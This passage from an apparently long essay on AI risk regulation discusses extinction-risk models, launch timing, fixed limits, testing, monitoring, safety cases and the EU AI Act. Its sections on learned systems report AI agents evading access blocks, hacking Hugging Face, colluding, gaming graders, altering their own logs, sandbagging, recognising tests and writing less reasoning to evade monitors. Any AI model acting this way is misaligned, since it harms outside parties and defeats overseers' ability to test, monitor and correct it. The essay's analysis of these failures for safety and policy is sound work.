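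Steel's reply works only if the same standard of evidence applies to both sides. Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, thinks regulators in practice notice the dangers of new technology but overlook the losses from restricting it. His proactionary principle starts from the freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on people who want to limit it. They would have to rely on science rather than popular fear, count the opportunities a restriction would destroy, and keep the restriction proportionate to the size and probability of the harm.

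More is right that delay can also cause irreversible losses. But his burden of proof works badly when the risk is ruin, because opponents may not get conclusive evidence until it is too late to use it. A cautious regulator can adopt his list of costs without his presumption in favour of going ahead, which is less persuasive.

### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for wealth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption per person by 10% for each year of use, but each year also carries a chance δ (delta) of ending humanity. Society should continue as long as:

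*growth rate > δ × value of a year of life*

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so he uses a value of 6. If δ is 1%, the yearly loss is 1% × 6, or 6%, which is less than the 10% growth, so society should start using the AI. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less use for additional money, so the value of a year of life rises. When it reaches 10, the loss equals the growth and society should stop using the AI.

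How soon this happens depends on risk aversion, which here means how quickly additional consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last. At 2 or more, no amount of consumption can raise well-being above a fixed limit.

| Risk aversion | Years of use if δ is 1% | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk | Years of use if δ is 2% |
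|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% | 0 |

The ceiling matters even if AI could make everyone infinitely rich. With a risk aversion of 2, well-being in Jones's model is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption and today's level is 1. Well-being today is therefore 6, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7. A one-time gamble on infinite wealth is worthwhile only if (1 − risk) × 7 is more than 6, so the risk has to be below 1/7, or about 14%. (This figure follows from his formula but is not one of his results.)

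Jones finds that if AI also reduces mortality, large extinction risks can become acceptable even to very risk-averse people. This is because more consumption quickly loses its value to someone already rich, while additional years of life are the same kind of good as the years extinction would take away.

Jones acknowledges making up the yearly risks of 1% and 2% to illustrate the model. With a risk aversion of 1, society should use the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1%, but not at all if it is 2%. Nobody can currently measure extinction risk that precisely. The 33% should not be read as permission, because a calculation can settle little when its main input is a guess. *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to decisions about pausing. In 2025, Houlden corrected a coding error and found that pausing is the best choice in some cases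 that his first results had missed.

### Bostrom's case for an early launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, can lead to more deaths than proceeding. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shares human goals could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

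His first calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 more years on average, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400. If a failed launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy as long as:

*(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40*

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The choice is seldom between now and never, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. Let *p* be the risk of extinction if the launch happened today and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m₀* before a successful launch and *m₁* after it. The best waiting time is:

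*ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)] ÷ r*

Suppose the initial risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, so *r* is about 0.105. With death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the best wait is 9.4 years. Launching then would still carry a 19% risk of killing everyone. If the initial risk is 20%, the best wait is eight months. If safety work makes no progress, the best choice in this version of the model is to launch immediately at a risk of 95% and not to launch at 99%.

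These results depend on how much people value the distant future. If they discount future years by 3% a year, a 50% risk that never falls becomes a reason not to launch at all. In most of Bostrom's more detailed models, the best policy is to develop the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Researchers could use the pause to study the finished system instead of guessing what it will be like. He also models safety tests whose results determine whether to launch, and concludes that responding to the evidence is better than fixing a launch date in advance.

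Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are alive now, which greatly raises the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If AI could prevent all of these deaths and only existing people count, a one-year delay is worthwhile when it lowers the extinction risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. If extinction would also prevent ten future lives for every person alive today, and those lives count equally, a reduction of 0.07 points is enough.

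Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to this restriction, especially from someone whose earlier work drew so much attention to future generations. He also argues that most people don't want what the model assumes they want, and that few would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. His main objection is the lack of any mention of consent. He thinks developers need the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, though not unanimity, which would amount to a ban.

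The surgery comparison is weakest here, because a heart patient decides about her own operation. The arithmetic also ignores who lives and who dies. Bostrom notes that the risk can be read as the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would therefore pass his first test, since that is an average of 56 years per person, but few people would call it a medical success.

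In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replies that he considers this outlook one part of a more complicated view and thinks it is worth examining separately. He isn't defending it as the correct one. That is a fair defence of the exercise. The paper draws no policy conclusions, so citing its 97% as an acceptable risk would misuse it.

Bostrom's argument makes Steel's consistency requirement harder to meet. If a delay leads to 170,000 deaths a day, it passes the threshold of 100 million deaths after about 19 months, and a rule that forbids the launch would also forbid the delay. But this conclusion requires credible evidence that the particular system would prevent those deaths, and a general hope that AI will cure ageing doesn't meet the standard that the regulator applied to the virus.

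### A rule for fixed limits

These arguments support a fixed limit in a fairly small number of cases. A regulator could impose one when all of the following are true:

- The harm could permanently destroy or cripple a whole society, or something equally impossible to replace.
- It could spread faster than anyone could contain it, or from copies that nobody can recall.
- Experts can describe a realistic way for it to happen, and tests or other evidence support the important steps.
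- Nobody can show that the probability is low enough, given all the other releases that carry a similar risk.
- The limit would not, on equally good evidence, cause a comparable catastrophe.

The second condition makes the limit depend on how the model is released as well as on the model itself. A developer might be allowed to host the virus model with some functions withheld, but not to publish its weights. The kidney damage from the medicines update doesn't meet the first condition, so the company should weigh it against the update's benefits. The same is true of instructions for making a poison from a common medicine, which are very unlikely to bring down a society.

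A developer shouldn't set this limit for itself, because the danger depends on everyone's releases and it sees only its own. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) adds that people who care mainly about their own survival should be willing to take larger gambles than would be rational for humanity. A public authority that answers to voters is a better choice, and since a virus crosses borders, governments would need to agree on the total. This falls well short of the worldwide consent that Haggstrom wants, but it at least lets people outside the company refuse. Until such an authority exists, a developer can publish its own limit and let outsiders check whether it complies.

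If governments accept a total risk of 1 in 1,000 over the next 100 releases of this kind, each release may carry a risk of about 1 in 100,000. To show this from its safety record alone, a developer would need about 300,000 comparable releases without a catastrophe, which is impossible. Lifting a limit therefore requires evidence about how the harm would happen. For the virus model, independent experts could remove its safeguards, train it further and find that it still gives no useful help. Or public health agencies could show that new vaccines and screening would contain an outbreak. Neither a few years without a catastrophe nor a larger promised benefit would be enough to lift the limit.

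The authority should also lift the limit if it no longer protects anyone, for instance because people can already download an equally dangerous model, or if the limit itself causes a comparable catastrophe. Bostrom lists many ways a pause can go wrong: work may move to secret or military projects, a temporary measure may become permanent, and a pause that comes too early may make people unwilling to accept a later one. A narrow limit with a fixed review date and no military exemption would avoid some of these problems. At each review, the developer should have to show that the danger has fallen, and the authority should have to publish the harms and losses the limit has caused.

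## Where the test fails for learned systems

The earlier steps depend on several assumptions. The company has to know roughly what the update might do in order to list its effects, and it has to assume that the assistant behaves the same way when nobody is testing it in order to rely on a test. Engineers can often justify such assumptions for a bridge or a pump because they designed every part. But nobody designed the assistant's answers one by one, and its makers can't tell from the weights what it will do in a situation they haven't tried.

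### Behaviour that nobody listed

An inventory includes only the effects that somebody thought of. In 2026 OpenAI gave a model trained to work alone for long periods to some of its staff, who saw failures that the usual tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one task, a public contest to train a small language model efficiently, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, although the contest rules called for posting them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way around the block on outside access, then posted there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already copied the method, and one of the later entries came from an Anthropic model. The harm was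 trivial, but it was irreversible and came from a model that OpenAI had not released.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added monitoring before restoring access for a limited group. When it replayed some of the earlier episodes, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were minor. This is a reasonable way to fix failures that have already been observed, but it can't provide tests for failures nobody has anticipated.

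A new version can also be better overall but worse in a way that nobody intended. Emergent misalignment is an extreme case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes a milder one. In simulated work for OpenAI's staff, Astra misbehaved less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

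The company can still limit surprises it can't list. It can add a row for unknown effects to the inventory and fill it in based on what the assistant can reach. An assistant that can only read leaflets and write answers has fewer ways to surprise anyone than one that can order medicines and edit a clinic's records. This is another reason to withhold tools whose actions nobody could reverse.

### Models that recognise tests

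Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, points out that safety benchmarks rely on the unstated assumption that behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use. This assumption fails when a model behaves better because it recognises the test.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task looked like an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it would misbehave. They found that these remarks affected how often it misbehaved. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya investigated how this habit arose. o3 made such remarks in 2% of alignment tests before one stage of reinforcement learning and 20.6% after it, although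 that stage aimed only to make the model more capable and included no alignment tests. They suspect that thinking about how a task will be graded helps a model earn high scores in general, so developers may produce the habit unintentionally.

Later models show higher rates of evaluation awareness. Apollo tested Astra for three days and found signs of this awareness in 50.6% of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. At the next setting down, the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Astra's behaviour looked much better than its predecessor's. In one task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that these low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Astra showed so much awareness and the testing time was so short.

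Other developers also report more signs that their models are aware of being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than Anthropic's earlier models did. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi finds much higher awareness in Google's safety report, with mixed evidence on whether it changed the results. OpenAI's next model showed more signs of this awareness than Astra, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

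Counting a model's remarks about being tested gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises a test, because it can do so without writing that down. Anthropic says this about Claude Mythos 5. One test of o3 checks whether the model will falsify a log under pressure. Between the end of the training stage described above and o3's release, reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have become more honest, or it may have stopped writing down what it was doing. OpenAI could not yet tell which.

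Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. In an Anthropic experiment, awareness made Claude Mythos Preview look somewhat better than it was. The company suppressed the patterns of internal activity that accompany a sense of being tested. According to hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, the model then became more willing to help people misuse it but hardly more deceptive or power-seeking, and it still misbehaved less than two older Claude models did without suppression.

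Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI put Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious action against outside targets that were not part of its task. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody real is affected, the result overstates the danger. But AISI adds that in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before they overstepped. So a model might do real damage because it mistakenly believes it is in a test.

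The obvious fix is to make tests more like real use. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue them, while another program simulated the tools' responses. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and Sol received 73. When a judge model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The simulation was still imperfect, since Astra showed test awareness in 9.6% of its runs, compared with 0.76% of the original records, which came from several models. Even without the tasks where either model showed test awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol.

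The company could do the same with last month's questions about medicines, if its users have agreed. It should replay whole conversations. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argues that single-question tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

### What a clean test is worth

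Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that its updated assistant is harmful in some specific way. It has a test that catches 90% of harmful models and never accuses a harmless one. The update passes. The chance that it is harmful anyway is:

*chance of being harmful and missed ÷ chance of passing = (0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 0.02 ÷ 0.82*

Suppose an update has a 20% chance of being harmful, and a test catches 90% of harmful models and passes every harmless one. A clean result lowers the chance of harm to about 2.4%, so the test is very informative. But suppose a harmful model would recognise the test 60% of the time and then behave well. The test can catch it only in the other 40% of cases, so detection falls to 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. A harmful model then passes 64% of the time, and the chance that the update is harmful after a clean result is (0.2 × 0.64) ÷ (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8),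 or about 13.8%, although the company sees the same clean result in both cases.

This calculation depends on how often recognising the test changes a model's behaviour, which the model's remarks don't show. If harmful models recognised the test 60% of the time but behaved better in only a fifth of those cases, the relevant figure would be 12%.

| Cases where a harmful model recognises the test and behaves well | Harmful models the test catches | Chance of harm after a clean result |
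|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.4% |
| 12% | 79% | 4.9% |
| 30% | 63% | 8.5% |
| 60% | 36% | 13.8% |
| 90% | 9% | 18.5% |

Repeating the test may not help. If harmful models recognise the test at random on each run, five clean runs at 36% detection provide about as much evidence as one clean run of the original test. But if 60% of harmful models recognise this kind of test every time, repetition catches only the remaining 40%. Even after a thousand clean runs, the chance of harm stays above (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8), or 13%. The company would learn more from one test of a quite different kind than from repeating this one.

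The same problem affects tests of what a model can do, because a model may deliberately do badly, which is called sandbagging. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes did this to avoid having its capabilities removed. A low score on instructions for making a poison is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it looks, although testers can partly correct for this by training the model to do its best on such questions.

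Long periods without an accident can mislead in a similar way. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, 20 years without an accident lower the chance of a disaster from 20% to about 8%. If the danger emerged at 40% of the assumed rate, the same 20 years would lower it only to about 14%.

### Copies that behave alike

The bound of 3/*n* on the rate of severe events treats every use as an independent observation. But all copies of the assistant run on the same weights. If ten thousand people ask about the same two medicines in similar words, the answers will tend to be all right or all wrong. The company learns a lot about that question from those uses, but hardly anything about other questions.

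Statisticians have a standard correction for surveys that interview many people in each of a few villages. Applied to the assistant, with *n* uses spread evenly over different situations and *m* uses in each, it gives:

*effective number of uses = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]*

ρ (rho) measures how strongly outcomes within one situation are correlated, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. Suppose a million uses without a severe event cover 100 kinds of situation, with 10,000 uses in each. If ρ is 0.5, the million uses provide about as much evidence as 200 independent ones, and the upper bound on the rate of severe events rises from 3 in a million to roughly 3 in 200. Even if ρ is only 0.01, they provide about as much evidence as 9,900 independent uses. These figures are rough because nobody knows the right ρ for an assistant or where one situation ends and the next begins.

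Small changes to a model's instructions can greatly change its behavior. When AISI told Astra more explicitly that the internet was off limits, malicious actions fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. In Apollo's labelling task, falsifications fell from 17 in 10,000 runs to none in 20,000 once the instructions explained what harm false labels would do. A company that had tested only the more careful wording would have had a nearly clean record and would not have known how the model behaved under the other wording.

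Ordinary software also repeats its faults, but a programmer can usually read the code and work out what triggers them. The assistant's makers can't list the situations in which it would go wrong, so they have to search for them. Shared weights make the search easier in one respect, because testers who put one copy in a rare situation learn a good deal about how the others would act there.

So the company should report how many kinds of use its trial covered (languages, medicines, conversation lengths, tools) alongside the number of uses. It should be as careful about allowing new kinds of use as about giving access to new people.

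### Harm from the test itself

Testing a model before release can itself cause harm, although the comparison of lab learning with learning by doing treated it as safe. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit software flaws. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, using tools. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards on tens of thousands of agents. It attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable research model that it used only internally.

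The best outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote it. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in the attack, which began on 11 July, although they recognised that it was outside their task.

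Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They looked for a general way to fool the program that scored them, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this program worked. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's data. Hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive that METR describes. The agents also believed that the program would check *how* they had solved the task, and they put much of their effort into defeating this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never built.

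The agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the records it evaluated. Anyone who relies on such records to reconstruct an incident or count clean uses has to allow for alterations.

METR's findings are limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and did not see all of the agents' messages. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that any removal important to the conclusions is noted in the text.

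Hugging Face noticed the attack before anyone knew who was behind it. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs of models breaking out of their test environments, and that the agents also got into other companies' systems.

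The first irreversible effect can therefore come before there is any release for the proportionality test to assess. Nobody had yet asked whether the research model's benefits justified its risks to outsiders, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test. Tests of dangerous abilities are especially prone to this problem, because testers often remove safeguards to see the most a model can do.

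A company should therefore make a short inventory for the test as well, covering which outside systems the model could reach if the isolation failed, who would notice, and how fast they could stop it. It should also check that the tasks are solvable. In the worked example on waiting, three months of testing prevented 56 hospital admissions on average. If the testing itself had carried a 1% chance of an accident causing 6,000 admissions, it would have done more harm than good. Testing a medicines assistant is very unlikely to be that dangerous, but testing a model's ability to attack hospital computers could be.

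OpenAI has since tightened its rules. It now halts a process that causes a security alert if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI has been slower to address the problem in its written governance framework. The version it wrote to meet Californian and EU rules applies its risk process to released models, and to internal ones only "in some cases". The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour. Without such an investigation, a developer may repair the test environment but leave the tendency in the model.

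### Monitoring in use

If tests before release are unreliable, the company can monitor the model after release. OpenAI now runs an automated monitor whenever Astra uses tools for its customers, which takes considerable computing power. The monitor reads the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Monitoring doesn't require anyone to have thought of the right test. Real use can also look like a test to a model, but this seems to be rare. Signs of it appeared in only 0.76% of OpenAI's original coding records.

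Monitoring works best for harms that take several steps. A monitor that detects an agent searching for passwords can stop the agent before it uses them. When the harm is a single wrong answer about a drug dose, the patient may have read it before the monitor reacts, and the company can only limit the number of later victims. Nobody can monitor the private copies of an open-weight model.

Monitoring also seems to be getting harder. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought reveals misbehaviour less often than that of earlier models. In one test, telling Astra about a monitor could make it write much less reasoning, which occasionally let it evade monitors that read only the reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from tests that instructed or pushed the model to evade monitoring, so it shows that Astra can do this, not that it tends to. Highly destructive actions are still visible without the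 reasoning. But if later models become harder to monitor at the same rate, OpenAI expects that it will soon be much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. Its next model was already better at evading monitors in some tests.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study the activity inside a model, which may show what its text leaves out. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of six models. Given one test question and one real question, a probe could tell which was which more than 70% of the time in every model. A developer could use such a probe to check whether a model's activity marks a particular test as a test, and rewrite the test if it does.

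A bolder method is to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested and run the test again, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* summarises work by Hua and colleagues (2025), who checked this method on a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. After they adjusted its internal activity, it behaved in the test as it did with real users. This is encouraging, but they knew what to look for because they had trained the model to do it. With an ordinary model, a tester who sees no change can't be sure whether there was nothing to find or the suppression failed.

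Examining a model's internal activity can also help distinguish mistakes from knowing violations. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. Teaching such a model the rules again would probably achieve little.

Probes are most useful if developers keep them out of training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training a model against a probe may only make the model better at avoiding detection. Outside testers also often lack the access to a model's internals that probes require. Apollo could not even read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's awareness with that of an older model.

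### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have long used them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to justify building a system, which includes training and fine-tuning it, as well as releasing it. This would address harm from testing more directly than any other reply, because the developer would have to make its argument before the dangerous model existed or became more capable.

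OpenAI did something close to this in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment. The decision was voluntary, and OpenAI itself judged when the evidence was good enough.

A safety case is only as reliable as its evidence, much of which comes from the same tests that models recognise. Suppose a regulator lets training continue only if the chance that the model is harmful is below 1%. If that chance starts at 20%, clean results would bring it below 1% only if the tests catch at least 96% of harmful models. If one harmful model in ten always recognises such tests and behaves well, running more of them can't raise the share caught above 90%.

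But the developer would at least have to state the assumption. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low. A good safety case for that conclusion would include how often the model recognised that it was being tested, how the developer measured this, and what result would have led the developer to a different conclusion. An outsider could then substitute a less favourable number and check whether the conclusion still held.

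### Regulating uses instead of models

If nobody can establish what a general model will do, regulators might do better to control what people use it for. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American think tank AEI, argues that current AI rules grew out of precautionary methods for an older kind of system, and that rules for specific applications would probably manage the risks of language models more effectively.

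The argument is strong for the medicines update. A regulator of medical products knows what a wrong dose does, can set an acceptable error rate, and can require follow-up of patients. Limiting how the assistant is used also limits the situations it will encounter, which makes a test more representative and a clean record more meaningful. If the company offered the assistant only for explaining prescriptions in two languages, its pharmacists could test a fair share of the questions users would ask.

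Rules for specific uses don't cover everything, though. A trait in a shared model appears in every product built on it, and each product's regulator would see only a few cases. The Hugging Face attack came from a test that no customer had asked for, with a model that had no approved use. No rule about a specific application, such as one on dosage errors, would have applied to it.

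## What the law requires, and three decisions checked against the test

No law requires a developer to apply the whole test before releasing or retraining a model. The EU's AI Act comes closest. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to look for and reduce certain large risks.

### Duties for the most advanced models

The Act calls these risks systemic. A systemic risk comes from the "high-impact capabilities" of a general-purpose model and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because it could foreseeably damage public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be one that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", from the developer through the makers of other products to the final users. An error that reaches a pharmacy chain, an insurer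 and a fitness app through one base model would fit that phrase. The definition has no criterion for whether the harm can be undone.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Hacker and colleagues object that this threshold could miss smaller models that are deeply built into important services, while covering large ones that few institutions use. A medicines assistant built on a modest model could reach 100 million people and still fall below the threshold. The European Commission can designate models on other grounds, but Hacker and colleagues consider these grounds too closely tied to the most advanced models. They prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Services Act, which imposes its systemic-risk duties on online platforms with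 at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of such a model to test it, including by attacking it, and to assess and reduce systemic risks that could come from its development, release or use. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties cover much of the inventory and the testing. But a developer can fulfil them without stating the benefit of the release or looking for a more reversible way to get it.

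A Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with Article 55. It goes further on release decisions, where developers who sign it set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and go ahead only if the systemic risks meet them. It also lists difficulty of reversal among the characteristics that can make a risk systemic. But the Code is voluntary, and developers who don't sign it can show that they comply with Article 55 in another way.

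In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act tacitly assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, which is doubtful for agents that act by themselves over long periods. Their example is an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small shop from a vending machine. After a poor start, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish, although an assessment done only at Anthropic would have suggested that it could run a shop reasonably well.

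### Acceptable residual harm

The Act has separate rules for systems used in high-risk areas, which would probably apply to the medicines assistant if it counted as a medical device. Its provider would have to remove risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls and warnings for the rest. The provider would also have to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a tired nurse copying a dose without checking it. It could put the system on the market only if it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

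The Act gives no figure for "acceptable". One can reasonably interpret the word using the British test of whether a further safeguard would be "grossly disproportionate". On this interpretation, the acceptable level falls as methods improve. For example, if someone finds a cheap way to halve the number of wrong doses, the previously accepted rate may no longer be acceptable.

This works less well for harms that nobody knows how to reduce. If no available safeguard would lower the rate of kidney damage, the company would have done everything practicable and patients would still lose their kidneys. The cost of the next safeguard can't settle whether the benefit justifies that loss. The company would have to ask that separately, and keep the old version if the answer is no.

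The high-risk duties were also not yet in force in 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

### Promises that their makers can change

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. Under its principle of proportionality, an AI method should be appropriate and proportionate to a legitimate aim, and nobody should use AI beyond what that aim requires. A human should make the final decision if its effects are irreversible or hard to reverse, or if it may involve life and death.

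The recommendation isn't binding. Its clause on human choice adds little to a release decision, since people at the company already make that decision. The clause is more useful for the assistant's actions after release. The company could apply it by requiring a person to confirm every prescription order and every deletion of a clinic's records.

Developers' frameworks cover release in more detail, but a developer can rewrite its framework when a rule becomes inconvenient. In 2023 OpenAI promised to release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and to continue developing only those at "high" or lower. Its 2025 version replaced these limits with a requirement that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The older rule set a level of risk above which OpenAI could not release a model, although a dangerous model could still have qualified if good safeguards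 lowered its score.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, Semafor reported. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic published a 186-page report concluding that its most capable models required no pause as long as it followed the safeguards described there. The same week, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework again because most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

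That is a fair reason to revise a document. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the company revised it for that reason or to allow a model it already wanted to release, unless the company publishes both versions and also applies the old one to that model.

### When proportionality protects the developer

The legal test binds the EU's own authorities, so a developer can object that the Commission's testing demands are disproportionate. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) ask how much testing a regulator may require under Article 55. Their article came out of workshops held by the Commission's AI Office, where several of them work, though they write in a personal capacity.

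For them, a test is suitable if it yields enough information about the risk. They suggest four criteria:

- **Realistic:** the test resembles real conditions, including incomplete information and human error.
- **Sensitive:** it can detect meaningful changes in performance, so it is neither so easy that every model passes nor so hard that every model fails.
- **Specific:** it measures abilities that matter for the particular danger.
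- **Rigorous:** it is valid and reliable as a measurement.

A test is necessary if no less burdensome test is at least as informative. The burden includes money, computing and staff time, and intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of the model or interruptions to a service.

Suppose a regulator can choose among three tests. Test A takes one day and catches half of all dangerous models, B takes ten days and catches 80%, and C takes 12 days and catches 75%. None of them flags a harmless model. The regulator may not demand C, because B catches more in less time. Both A and B pass this step, because A is faster and B catches more.

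Choosing between them is the balancing step, and it depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous. If the chance is 20%, a clean result lowers it to about 11% with A and about 5% with B, and B's larger reduction may well be worth nine more days. If the chance is only 1%, a clean result lowers it to 0.5% with A and 0.2% with B, and the extra days are harder to justify.

Mougan and colleagues would also consider the developer's size and whether it created the burden itself. For example, a company that has announced a Friday launch set its own deadline, so it can't fairly object that a week of testing would delay the launch. Because precaution is also binding in EU law, they give considerable weight to testing until the regulator is confident enough about the risk.

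One example of the method involves an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. Three existing tests measure this ability.

| Test | What it involves | What the regulator learns | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Planted flaws, with the relevant code pointed out to the model | Failure is informative, but success is only a weak sign of danger | Low |
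| BountyBench | More stages of an attack, in conditions closer to a security expert's work | How far the model gets and where it fails | Several systems to set up, and more computing |
| CyberGym | A larger and more varied set of flaws, from discovery to exploitation | The most realistic and statistically reliable result | Apparently the highest |

Each test is necessary in the sense that it can provide information the others can't provide as cheaply. A regulator might therefore start with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if it sees signs of higher risk.

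The first stage is the weak point. Mougan and colleagues reason that a model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to succeed at a real one. That holds if the model performs as well as it can, but a dangerous model could deliberately fail the cheap first test, and the regulator would then never order the expensive one. Training the model to do its best before the first test adds to the cost, but without that training, a failure shouldn't end the testing.

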